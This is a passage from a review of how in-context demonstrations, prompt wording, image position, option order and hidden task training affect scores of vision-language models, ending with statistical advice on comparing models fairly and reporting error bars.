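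Wrong answers in the demonstrations can lower a model's score. Yilmaz, Petrova and colleagues (2026) replaced 30% of the demonstrations' answers with wrong ones, and their baseline model's score on VizWiz fell from 50.3% to 44.6% with four demonstrations. Their method for making prompts more robust, *TraceICL*, compares the demonstrations with the query, removes near-duplicates, and marks which picture belongs to which text. A small second model then estimates how plausible each demonstrated answer is, and the main model gives less weight to implausible ones. With this method, the score fell only from 52.6% to 50.3%.

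The drop in accuracy shows that false answers can hurt performance, but it doesn't show why. Yilmaz and colleagues took the false answers from other questions, so a question about colour might be paired with the answer "Tuesday". This disrupts the format as well as the link between picture and answer. They describe models as copying wrong answers "verbatim", but they measured accuracy and didn't count copies. The underlying model dates from 2023, so the size of the drop may not apply to current models.

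Flipped answers are a more direct test, because to follow them a model has to contradict the answer it would otherwise give. In *From Introspection to Best Practices*, the demonstrations gave the wrong answer to yes-or-no questions such as whether a picture shows two cats. Small models didn't follow the flipped rule when the demonstrations were random, but learned to follow it when the demonstrations had similar text to the query. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* criticises this evidence, arguing that flipping an answer is an easy shortcut that needs no visual evidence. When the prompt contains very similar questions, a model might appear to follow the rule just by repeating their answers.

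### Newer models on familiar tasks

Most of the tests so far used models from 2023 and 2024. In *Mimicking or Reasoning*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) began with similar models but took the examples from a different dataset than the test questions. For instance, a question that needed outside knowledge might follow examples about reading words in pictures. If the model learned from the examples how to answer questions about images, they should still have helped.

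OpenFlamingo, an open copy of Flamingo, improved steadily with more demonstrations from the dataset being tested, but gained little or nothing from demonstrations from another dataset. Huang and colleagues traced part of this difference to exact-match scoring, because examples from another dataset led the model to answer in the wrong format.

They then turned to newer models, including Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. To make the demonstrations more informative, they added a chain of reasoning to each one when testing versions trained or instructed to reason. For every model, they compared the zero-shot score with the best score from one, two, four or eight demonstrations. Counting each version and each Gemini setting separately, the results were:

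| Dataset | Comparisons | Few-shot higher | Zero-shot higher | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| TextVQA | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| A-OKVQA | 14 | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| ScienceQA | 14 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| M³CoT | 14 | 6 | 8 | 0 |

On the last three datasets, which test reasoning, few-shot prompts beat the zero-shot score in only 15 of 42 comparisons, even though they had several chances to beat a single score. A language model graded these answers, so format mattered less. On OK-VQA, the evaluators compared the text of the answers with reference answers, and demonstrations usually helped. The 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 rose from 20.1% to 44.0%. Such a large gain on general questions probably comes mostly from format.

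Better reasoning in the demonstrations didn't help reliably. Huang and colleagues filtered out examples where the model had reached a wrong answer, and gave it reference explanations to work from. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, no combination changed a score by more than 1.5 points. They concluded that current models don't make effective use of the information in demonstrations.

Huang and colleagues' results are good evidence that models don't learn from examples on familiar benchmarks, but they leave open whether models learn when a task requires it. Huang and colleagues distinguish tasks that make sense without examples from tasks that don't, and all their main experiments use the first kind. Zong and colleagues had already called such tasks a poor test of learning. In the basic version of Huang and colleagues' method, the model also wrote the reasoning for its own demonstrations,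 so these couldn't contain much that it didn't already know.

### Tasks that depend on the demonstration pictures

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *True Multimodal In-Context Learning Needs Attention to the Visual Context*, designed a benchmark for this second kind of task. *TrueMICL* has seven tasks that are meant to be unsolvable without the demonstration pictures. In one, each picture shows a clock, and the model has to work out from the examples that it should multiply the two numbers the hands point to. Chen and colleagues compared no demonstrations, four with their pictures removed, and four complete ones. The first three rows give the average accuracy (%) on the seven tasks:

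| Model and test | No demonstrations | Text only | Text and pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, *TrueMICL* | 36.4 | 41.0 | 77.7 |
| Idefics3, *TrueMICL* | 26.0 | 29.1 | 42.0 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision, *TrueMICL* | 23.0 | 27.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2-VL, VQAv2 | 78.6 | 78.7 | 79.1 |

The comparison of the first and last rows is the best evidence in this debate. With the demonstration pictures, the same model gained almost nothing on ordinary questions but 37 points on questions that required them. The earlier finding that pictures hardly matter was therefore largely due to the benchmarks used. Format imitation can't explain the 37-point gain, because the text-only demonstrations had the same answers in the same format.

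The benchmark has some weaknesses. Most of its tasks have only 100 test questions, and the sudoku task doesn't require demonstrations, since Qwen2-VL scored 88% on it without any. The gains from demonstrations were also uneven. On the clock task, even complete demonstrations raised Qwen2-VL's accuracy only from 24% to 31%.

Chen and colleagues distinguish recognising a task the model has already learned from learning a new link between inputs and answers. *TrueMICL* separates these only partly. In a task with a hidden arithmetic operation, the model can already add and multiply, and the demonstrations show which operation to use. In another task, the model must name characters introduced in the examples. The name may be new, but the model can find it by matching the query to the most similar demonstration picture and repeating that answer. Copying is the right strategy here, though it requires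 using the pictures.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether models attend too little to the pictures. They added about 160 adjustable numbers that strengthen or weaken a model's attention to each picture, then trained only these on 30 examples per task. Qwen2-VL's average rose from 77.7% to 83.0%. This suggests the model hadn't made full use of the demonstration pictures, but the gain required training as well as a prompt.

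A direct comparison with text gives a similar picture. Wang and Li (2026), in *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, built a task in which one object differs from the rest in shape and another in colour. The demonstrations show which difference counts. Each problem has a version in words and a version in pictures, and the accuracies (%) were:

| Model | Words, 0 shots | Words, 4 shots | Pictures, 0 shots | Pictures, 4 shots |
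|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 38.8 | 88.4 | 45.2 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 50.0 | 80.5 | 43.6 | 76.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 49.4 | 91.4 | 44.6 | 72.9 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 50.0 | 89.7 | 48.0 | 78.8 |

Without demonstrations, even a model that sees the pictures perfectly has to guess between two rules, which explains the scores near 50%. Four demonstrations with pictures raised scores by 18 to 33 points. Wang and Li emphasise that the models learned less from pictures than from words, but they did learn from both.

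One objection is that the demonstrations' text alone reveals the rule. An answer such as "grey" shows that the task is about colour, even without the picture. On a similar task in *TrueMICL*, text-only demonstrations added 5 points for Qwen2-VL, while demonstrations with images and text added 45. This suggests that the text isn't the main explanation, at least for that model.

Wang and Li also found that, in the models' middle layers, attention linked the answer in each demonstration to the right object in its picture, even when the model later got the query wrong. The query drew on the demonstrations only in later layers, where these links had weakened. They concluded that models work out the rule from the examples but often fail to apply it.

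Their causal evidence for this is limited. When they forced the models to spread attention evenly over the image, accuracy on the picture version fell to about 45–52% in three models and to zero in Gemma-3 27B. Gemma had scored 48% without demonstrations, so the change may have disrupted its vision or its ability to answer at all. They also tried to help the models by carrying the links from the middle layers into later ones, but on four tasks this raised scores by at most 1.1 points, and sometimes not at all. If failed transfer is the main obstacle, this method removes very little of it.

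The evidence supports a limited kind of learning. When a task requires it, models can use demonstration pictures to work out which rule applies or what a new name refers to. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* reports that the gain in counting animals' legs disappeared when the demonstration pictures were blank. These tests don't establish that a few demonstrations can give a model a visual skill it lacked. On familiar benchmarks, most of the benefit seems to come from the demonstrations' format and from answers in them that happen to be useful.

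### When demonstrations and queries differ

A model that learns from its examples can learn something false from them. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 in *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Large Multimodal Models* (CVPR 2025).

They first changed the balance of answers. Each prompt had eight demonstrations from two classes, in proportions from 1:7 to 7:1, while the test images stayed the same. The accuracies (%) on three sets of chest scans were:

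| Model and dataset | Balanced, 4:4 | Worst uneven mix | Best uneven mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, XCOVFour | 91.7 | 82.0 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4, NIH-Chest | 75.7 | 66.3 | 71.9 |
| GPT-4, CT-XCOV | 54.0 | 44.5 | 50.2 |
| Gemini, XCOVFour | 82.8 | 69.9 | 74.5 |
| Gemini, NIH-Chest | 68.0 | 60.3 | 67.6 |
| Gemini, CT-XCOV | 79.0 | 65.9 | 74.2 |

The balanced prompt did best in five of the six rows, and unbalanced prompts lowered scores by up to 13 points. Zhang and colleagues found that the models' predictions shifted with the label proportions in the prompt, an effect called majority-label bias. The harm doesn't always grow with the imbalance, though, since GPT-4 did better on XCOVFour with a 7:1 mix than with an even one.

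Their second experiment used misleading patterns, known as spurious correlations. Suppose every cat in the demonstrations is a drawing and every dog is a photograph, while the queries are photographs of cats and drawings of dogs. A model that learns to tell drawings from photographs will get every query wrong.

On a set of coloured handwritten digits, two such demonstrations reduced GPT-4's accuracy from 89.6% to 49.0%, while eight reduced it only to 80.3%. On a set of pictures in different artistic styles, two demonstrations reduced its accuracy from 85% to 73%, but eight raised it to 97%.

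Zhang and colleagues found mixed results, though they concluded that such patterns pose a substantial threat. With eight misleading demonstrations, seven of the ten combinations of model and dataset scored higher than with none. The experiment also didn't test demonstrations without the misleading pattern, so it can't separate the harm done by the pattern from the ordinary effects of adding examples. The large drop on coloured digits is still a good reason to check small demonstration sets for accidental patterns, especially when the model gets only two examples.

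Examples from another source did much less harm. Examples that differed from the queries in style or setting helped GPT-4 and Gemini nearly as much as matching ones did.

### Bias between groups of people

The mix of answers in the demonstrations can also differ between groups of people. Xu and colleagues studied this in GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two tasks, telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones and finding collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The skin test had 104 photographs, half of light skin and half of dark skin, with 25% of the lesions malignant in each group. The X-ray test had 100 images, half from each sex.

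Increasing the share of positive answers in the prompt made the models give more positive answers, in most cases almost in proportion. Claude declined to answer so many of the X-ray questions that its results on them were unreliable.

Next, Xu and colleagues kept the number of demonstrations constant but made the condition more common in one group than in the other. Most models then predicted the condition more often for new patients from that group. The gap between the groups' predicted rates reached about 30 percentage points on skin lesions and 10 on X-rays. The models identified skin tone from photographs very accurately but were worse at identifying sex from X-rays, which may be why the effect was weaker on X-rays.

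Following the rates in the prompt may make a model more accurate if a condition really is more common in one group at a particular hospital. But a small demonstration set rarely reflects the true rates. With eight random examples, four from each group, one group could easily have two malignant lesions and the other none, and the model might then treat this chance difference as a real one.

Balancing the examples didn't fully solve the problem. With equal malignancy rates in both groups, GPT-4o predicted malignancy about 10 points more often on dark skin, up from almost no gap without examples. Gemini's gap narrowed slightly from about 20 points. GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines the share of malignant lesions a model finds with how often its malignant predictions are right, rose for patients with dark skin and fell for those with light skin. Both changes occurred whether the examples showed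 dark skin, light skin or both.

The 10-point gap is uncertain because each group had only 52 test images, about 13 of them malignant. If a model labels a quarter of lesions malignant, the standard error of the difference between two such groups is about 8 points. The 30-point gap is much harder to attribute to chance.

In-context examples can also affect which gender a model assigns to a person in a picture. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) gave six models examples showing only men or only women. They subtracted each model's error rate on women from its error rate on men, so a negative figure means more errors on women. Without examples, MiniCPM scored −27.5 points when choosing between "his" and "her" for people at work. Eight examples showing only women moved the score to +27.2, which reversed the bias but left its size almost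 unchanged.

The effect was weaker in captions and absent in question answering, where the answers usually don't mention gender. Retrieval didn't help, and the retrieved demonstrations reflected the imbalance in the caption pool, which had 538 pictures of men and 267 of women. Standard measures of caption quality stayed almost the same while the errors shifted from one gender to the other, so a tester who reported only those measures would have missed the change.

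## Whether zero-shot testing avoids the problem

Zero-shot testing uses no demonstrations, so biases from demonstrations can't affect the score. But the tester still decides how to word the instruction, where to put the image, how to order the answer options and how to interpret the model's output. In some well-known papers, the "zero-shot" prompt contained examples.

### Zero-shot prompts that contain examples

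For tasks with free answers, Alayrac and colleagues built Flamingo's zero-shot prompt from two solved examples without their images. A captioning prompt looked roughly like this:

```
Output: A dog asleep on a red sofa.
Output: Two boats near a stone bridge.
(photograph: the query)
Output:
```

Alayrac and colleagues preferred prompting Flamingo with two examples to giving it a written instruction, since tuning the instruction on labelled examples would not be truly zero-shot. With only one example, Flamingo tended to imitate the example's text and did much worse, while more than two helped only slightly. When the model only had to score a fixed list of answers, it needed no examples.

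Other researchers copied the method. *OpenFlamingo* (Gao, Awadalla and colleagues, 2023) used the same two-example prompt. *PaLM2-VAdapter* (2024) used four question-and-answer pairs from the training set. *De-Diffusion Makes Text a Strong Cross-Modal Interface* (2023), which describes a way to turn pictures into text for a language model, tried 4 to 32 text-only examples and still called the setting zero-shot. Without examples, the language model's answers came in so many formats that exact-match scoring didn't work.

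The tester still has to choose which text-only examples to use. Gao and colleagues normally drew the two examples at random. When they instead chose the two whose images were most similar to the query image, OpenFlamingo-9B's "0-shot" CIDEr score on Flickr30K, a captioning dataset, fell from 59.5 to 39.2. They suspect that the model copied details from the captions of similar pictures.

The random choice of examples also clearly affected these zero-shot scores. On HatefulMemes, the scores of four of the five OpenFlamingo models varied more across three random draws with "0 shots" (standard deviations of 2.2 to 2.5 points) than with four shots (0.6 to 1.4 points), though three draws give only a rough estimate of the variation.

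*Emu* reports zero-shot scores both with and without two text-only examples. On two sets of questions about videos, MSVD-QA and MSRVTT-QA, the choice decides whether Emu beats Flamingo-9B:

| Dataset | Emu, no examples | Emu, two text-only examples | Flamingo-9B, two text-only examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 52.0 | 52.9 | 51.8 |
| OK-VQA | 38.2 | 42.8 | 44.7 |
| MSVD-QA | 18.8 | 34.3 | 30.2 |
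| MSRVTT-QA | 8.3 | 17.8 | 13.7 |

The examples may not explain the whole difference, because in the runs without them Emu first wrote a caption and then answered.

Older zero-shot scores therefore need careful interpretation. A table in *OBELICS* (2023) gives Idefics-9B a zero-shot score of 46.0 on COCO captions and Flamingo-9B a score of 79.4. With four demonstrations, they score 93.0 and 93.1. The table doesn't describe the zero-shot prompts, so it doesn't show how much of the 33-point gap comes from the models rather than the prompts.

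### The wording of the instruction

Instruction-tuned models can do without text-only examples, but they still need an instruction. *Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) measured how much the wording of that instruction matters. It tested ten models zero-shot on the same multiple-choice questions with 61 different prompts. The questions came from MMStar (single images), MMMU-Pro (one or more images) and MVBench (videos). The simplest prompt was "Answer with the option letter from the given choices directly." Others changed the layout, asked for step-by-step reasoning or promised a reward.

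Ismithdeen and colleagues report that minor changes to the prompt shifted accuracy by up to 15% for some prompts and models. When they repeated the MMStar tests on the open models with the same prompt, the standard deviation was below 0.3 points, so chance explains little of the shift.

Serious testers wouldn't use some of the prompts. Ismithdeen and colleagues class 18 of the 61 as negative, meaning misleading or adversarial. One suggests that option A has a 25% chance of being right. Another tells the model to act as a careless student, which cut the accuracy of the two proprietary models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, by about half. Lower accuracy after such an instruction arguably shows that the model followed it well.

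A fairer measure is the trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest 10% of a model's scores and averages the rest. These are the accuracies (%) of four models on MMMU-Pro, in its version with four options:

| Model | Simplest prompt | Trimmed mean over prompts |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-38B | 59.3 | 57.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.3 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4o | 53.5 | 57.8 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 49.5 | 47.8 |

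Gemini leads GPT-4o by 4.8 points with the simplest prompt but trails it by 0.8 points on the trimmed mean. MMMU-Pro has 1,730 questions, so the standard error of a difference between two models is at most about 1.7 points. Gemini's lead is therefore probably real for that prompt, but it doesn't hold for prompts in general. A zero-shot tester who uses a single prompt can make the same mistake as a few-shot tester who uses a single set of demonstrations.

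The eight open models did best with short, direct prompts and scored lower when prompts had complex layouts, bad grammar or requests for step-by-step reasoning. The two proprietary models handled complex layouts and bad grammar well, but did better when the prompt left room for reasoning and worse when it allowed only a letter. Overall, the proprietary models were more sensitive to the prompt. Ismithdeen and colleagues grouped the prompts into 15 categories, and both proprietary models varied more than the overall median in every one, while most of the open models did so in only six.

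Ismithdeen and colleagues attribute the difference to more thorough instruction tuning. That is plausible, but two proprietary models from 2024 are a small sample. Part of the effect also comes from extra computation rather than wording itself, since a model that reasons before answering does more computation than one that must answer at once. Models that always reason first may be less sensitive to this particular change.

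Demonstrations might make the wording of instructions matter less. Ismithdeen and colleagues mention this possibility as a reason for leaving demonstrations out, but didn't test it. The indirect evidence is mixed. Demonstrations can show the answer format, so a vague instruction about format should do less harm. But in *TwinICL*, adding a sentence that told GPT-5.4 to look for a shared rule raised its score by 14 points, even with 16 demonstrations in the prompt. A direct test would give the same models the same set of instructions with and without demonstrations and compare the spread in scores.

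### Whether the image comes before the question

A tester also has to put the image somewhere in the prompt. Gupta and Gandelsman (2026), in *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, tested three open models with the image either before or after the question and its options. Nothing else in the prompt changed. Besides MMStar, they used RealWorldQA, which has questions about everyday scenes, and AI2D, which has questions about diagrams. The accuracies (%) were:

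| Model | Position of the image | MMStar | RealWorldQA | AI2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | First | 61.6 | 61.8 | 83.6 |
| InternVL2-8B | Last | 35.5 | 38.2 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | First | 62.1 | 67.8 | 84.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Last | 45.3 | 60.0 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | First | 63.9 | 71.6 | 88.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Last | 44.9 | 65.5 | 78.5 |

In all nine comparisons, scores were 6 to 26 points higher with the image first than with it last. The models still made some use of an image that came last. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 45.3% on MMStar with the image at the end and 26.6% with no image.

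These effects are larger than most differences between models of this size. Suppose one laboratory tests InternVL2-8B with the image first and another tests Qwen3-VL-8B with the image last. On MMStar, InternVL2-8B would appear to lead by 16.7 points, although it trails by 2.3 when both are tested with the image first.

Gupta and Gandelsman also recovered most of the lost accuracy by briefly training the model on each question, without using the correct answer, to give the same answer with the image last as with the image first. This raised InternVL2-8B's image-last score on MMStar from 35.5% to 61.5%. Because the training changes the model under test, an evaluator would do better to put the image first and report that order. All three models have 7 or 8 billion weights, and larger ones may be less sensitive to the image's position.

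### The order of the answer options

The order of the answer options can also affect scores on multiple-choice tests. A model that is unsure may favour a particular letter, so its score depends on how often that letter is correct. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, note that small text models have an especially strong bias towards option A. Removing demonstrations doesn't remove this bias, because the options are part of the query.

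MMBench, a multiple-choice benchmark for multimodal models, uses a circular test to control for it. The tester asks each question as many times as it has options and moves every option along by one place each time. Suppose a picture shows five mugs and the options are 3, 4, 5 and 6:

| Pass | A | B | C | D | Correct letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | C |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 3 | B |
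| 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 4 | A |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 5 | D |

The model gets credit only if it is right in all four passes. If it always answers A, it is right in only one pass, so it gets no credit.

The test also removes most of the benefit of guessing. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, its expected scores are

$$\text{ordinary} = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad \text{circular} = k + \frac{1-k}{4^4}$$

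A model that knows 60% of the answers would score 70% on the ordinary test and 60.2% on the circular one.

The circular test also lowers the scores of models whose answers vary for other reasons. If a model has a 90% chance of being right in each pass, independently of the others, it gets all four right only 66% of the time. Circular scores therefore aren't comparable with ordinary accuracy, and a tester who only wants to cancel out letter bias could average the four passes instead. Both methods make a four-option test four times as long, and neither controls for the wording of the instruction.

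### Extracting the answer

After the model responds, a program must extract the answer from its output. Ismithdeen and colleagues checked their program by hand on MMStar. It extracted the same letter as a human reader from 99.7% of InternVL2.5-38B's outputs and 99.3% of GPT-4o's. Errors this rare can't explain differences of several points. The researchers credit the high rates to their prompts, which explicitly asked for a letter.

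Free-form answers are harder to score. Gao and colleagues limited OpenFlamingo's answers to visual questions to five tokens and required an exact match with a reference answer. When asked what a sheep was trying to do, the model wrote "it is trying to get" before reaching the limit. The accepted answers were "get out" and "escape", so the response counted as an error, although the model may have been about to give the right answer.

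Errors in extracting answers from models' responses distort a ranking when they affect some models more than others. If the extraction program misses one in ten of a wordy model's correct answers but none of a terse model's, a true accuracy of 70% is recorded as 63% for the wordy model only. Zero-shot tests are more prone to this problem than few-shot tests because they include no examples showing the model how short its answer should be.

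### Examples hidden in training

A model tested without examples in the prompt may still have been trained on examples of the task, either from a benchmark's training set or from questions in the same format. The developer chose those examples, and the tester usually can't see them.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this "training on the test task". It differs from leakage, in which the test questions themselves end up in the training data. Alayrac and colleagues guarded against leakage by removing training images that matched pictures in several of their benchmarks, but a model can still be trained on similar questions after this kind of filtering. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that such training makes comparisons between models misleading, though they don't regard it as cheating.

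To measure the effect, they tested 56 text base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to describe adding instruction data to pretraining. Newer models also tend to use more computing power, so they fitted the equation

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

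Here *A* is accuracy, *C* is the computing power used in pretraining, and *r* is the guessing rate. The constant $c_e$ is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, $\alpha$ is how fast they improve after that, and $\varepsilon$ is random error. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' average advantage at equal computing power.

The newer models' advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same further training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. This reduced the gap to 0.5 points on each test, so the older models had trailed mostly because they lacked practice.

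A second experiment suggests that, on knowledge tests, much of this practice concerned the format. ARC, a set of science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, normally don't list the options in the prompt. The tester takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. Scored this way, newer and older models differed by about a point or less. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions as multiple choice with lettered options, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. If this lead came from memorised answers or greater knowledge, it should have appeared in both formats.

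These were few-shot tests, with 5 demonstrations for MMLU and GSM8K, 10 for HellaSwag and 25 for ARC. Hidden practice therefore also affects few-shot testing, and a few demonstrations in the prompt don't make up for it.

As a remedy, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same, sufficient training on the task before testing it. They checked this by training some older models on the task, which gave those models an artificial lead of 8.6 points on MMLU. Training all the models on the task then reduced the difference to 0.6 points.

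The method requires a large amount of suitable training data and access to the model's weights, which rules out most proprietary models. It also measures how a model performs after this training, which is useful to someone choosing a model to adapt. Someone who will use the model as it is would want an ordinary benchmark, which measures its current performance.

This evidence comes from text models, but multimodal models such as InstructBLIP could also have been trained on tasks like those used to test them. In *FewMMBench* (2026), demonstrations helped base models far more than instruction-tuned ones, which is consistent with tuning having already taught the latter what the demonstrations show. But tuning also teaches models to follow instructions in general, so this result doesn't show that they were trained on the particular task. Applying the same-preparation method to open multimodal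 models would be a better test.

### Which sources of variation remain

Removing demonstrations solves some of these problems but not others:

| Source of variation | Does zero-shot testing remove it? |
|---|---|
| Choice, number and order of demonstrations | Yes, if the prompt has no text-only examples either |
| Mix of answers among the demonstrations | Yes, on the same condition |
| Wording of the instruction | No |
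| Position of the image | No |
| Order of the answer options | No, but circular testing controls for it |
| Errors in extracting the answer | No, and they may become more common |
| Practice on the task during training | No |

Few-shot tests share all the problems in the last five rows and also require choosing examples, so a zero-shot tester has fewer choices to make. This doesn't guarantee a steadier score. Demonstrations add variation but can reduce formatting errors, and which effect is larger depends on the model and the task.

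The remaining choices are easier to standardise than a demonstration set. A tester can publish the instruction in a sentence and always put the image first. But using the same prompt for every model can still favour some models over others. The simplest prompt in *Promptception* suited most of the open models but lowered GPT-4o's performance.

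## How to compare models fairly and report the uncertainty

A test is comparable if two laboratories that run it on the same model get about the same score. It is general if its conclusion also holds for prompts that the testers didn't try. Using one fixed prompt makes a test comparable but not general, because the result may depend on that prompt. Testers can come closer to a test that is both comparable and general by agreeing on a way to draw demonstration sets, running the model with several of them, and reporting the average score with its uncertainty.

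*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a larger population of possible questions, so a score is an estimate with sampling error. The same reasoning applies to demonstrations, which are usually a far smaller sample.

### Tables that mix settings

In December 2023, Google announced that its new model, Gemini Ultra, had scored 90.04% on the knowledge test MMLU. Its launch post compared this with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4, but the two scores came from different methods, as The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why Are People Bashing Google Gemini if It's Better Than GPT-4?* points out. OpenAI used five demonstrations, while Google used CoT@32, in which the model reasons through each question 32 times and gives the most common answer if enough attempts agree. Otherwise it gives the answer it would have given without reasoning.

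The technical report, Google's *Gemini*, has scores (%) for both models with both methods:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 demonstrations | 83.7 | 86.4 | GPT-4 by 2.7 |
| CoT@32 | 90.04 | 87.29 | Gemini by 2.75 |

Changing the method added 6.3 points to Gemini's score and 0.9 to GPT-4's. These results suggest that Gemini benefited more from repeated reasoning, but the launch comparison made Gemini look better in general. A week later, Microsoft ran GPT-4 with a more elaborate prompting method and reported 90.10%, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 0.25 points, and GPT-4's lead of 0.06 points is too small to show that it is the better model.

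The same report also mixed shot counts. Its row for the mathematics problems in GSM8K listed Claude 2 with no demonstrations, PaLM 2 with five and Grok 1 with eight.

Multimodal comparisons can go wrong in the same way. On MSVD-QA, a video question-answering benchmark, Emu without examples scores 11.4 points below Flamingo-9B's "zero-shot" result, but Flamingo-9B's prompt included two text-only examples. When both models get two such examples, Emu leads by 4.1 points.

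Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *LMMs-Eval*, their paper on a widely used multimodal testing tool, that no setup is best, but that testers must use the same one for every model they compare. A shared setup can still suit some models badly. In the paper's results, Qwen-VL-Chat scored 1.7% on RealWorldQA, while LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model of similar size, scored 55.8%. The low score probably reflects the format of Qwen-VL-Chat's answers more than its vision.

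### The error of a few-shot score

Suppose a tester runs *K* demonstration sets on the same *N* questions. The score on question *i* with set *k* is 1 or 0, and can be written as

$$s_{ik} = \mu + a_k + b_i + e_{ik}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all the sets and questions that the tester might have drawn. The term $a_k$ is how much set *k* raises or lowers scores on average, and $b_i$ is how much easier or harder question *i* is than average. The term $e_{ik}$ is everything else, including luck and any effect a set has on some questions but not others.

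If these terms are independent, the average of all the scores has the variance

$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{NK}$$

For answers that are either right or wrong, $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2$ is at most $p(1-p)$, where *p* is the accuracy. This gives a simpler and slightly cautious formula for the standard error:

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_a^2}{K} + \frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

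Take a model with 60% accuracy on 1,000 questions, and suppose its scores have a standard deviation of 3 points between sets. In squared percentage points, the question part is 60 × 40 / 1,000 = 2.4, and the set part is 9 with one set or 0.9 with ten. The standard error is therefore $\sqrt{11.4} \approx 3.4$ points with one set and $\sqrt{3.3} \approx 1.8$ with ten. Other combinations give these standard errors, in points:

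| Demonstration sets | 1,000 questions | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

With only one set of in-context examples, testing ten times as many questions barely reduces the uncertainty. The tester also can't detect the problem from the data, because one set can't show how much scores vary between sets. The usual formula includes only the variation from the choice of questions and gives a standard error of 1.5 points, so the tester would report a 95% confidence interval of about 60 ± 3 when it should be about 60 ± 7.

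Running ten sets on every question requires ten times as many model answers as running one. To avoid this, evaluators can divide the 1,000 questions at random among the ten sets, so the model answers each question only once. By the simpler formula, the standard error is still 1.8 points. Brown and colleagues went further with GPT-3 and drew new demonstrations for every question, which averages out most of the luck in choosing them.

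Designs that use less compute estimate the average score well but estimate the spread across sets of in-context examples poorly. With 100 questions per set, each set's score has a standard error of about 5 points, which can obscure a true spread of 3 points.

The number of example sets also limits how precisely the tester can measure the spread in scores. If scores follow a bell curve and those from ten sets have a standard deviation of 3 points, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is 2.1 to 5.5 points. If only three sets give the same standard deviation, the interval is 1.6 to 19 points.

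### Correlated questions and random answers

The question part of the formula assumes the questions are independent, but many multimodal benchmarks include several questions about one picture or video. If a model misreads it, the model may get all of them wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which treat such questions as a group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 and the ordinary one 0.44. Demonstration sets create the same problem on a larger scale, since each set influences all the answers obtained with it.

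A model that samples its answers can also give different answers to the same prompt. Running each question several times and averaging the results reduces this noise. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1, two runs per question reduce the variance of the overall score by a third, and six runs reduce it by five-ninths. More runs can't reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

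Miller advises against lowering the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, just to get steadier scores. At temperature zero, a model will always get a true-or-false question right if it had a 60% chance of answering correctly, and always get it wrong if it had a 40% chance. The answers no longer vary between runs, but the differences between questions grow. In one of Miller's examples, the minimum variance tripled.

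Tools for these calculations are now easier to find. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a software library for confidence intervals, clustered errors and other tests, and warns that a model's score can change between runs by more than the reported gap between two models. For data with several outputs per input, Indeed's *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends the bootstrap, the resampling method used for the error bars in *SMMILE*. Few-shot testers can adapt it by resampling both the questions and the demonstration sets.

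### The best of ten sets

A developer who tries ten sets of in-context examples may be tempted to publish the highest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 3 points, this adds 4.6 points, so a model that averages 60% would appear to score 64.6%. Choosing the better of two sets adds 1.7 points on average.

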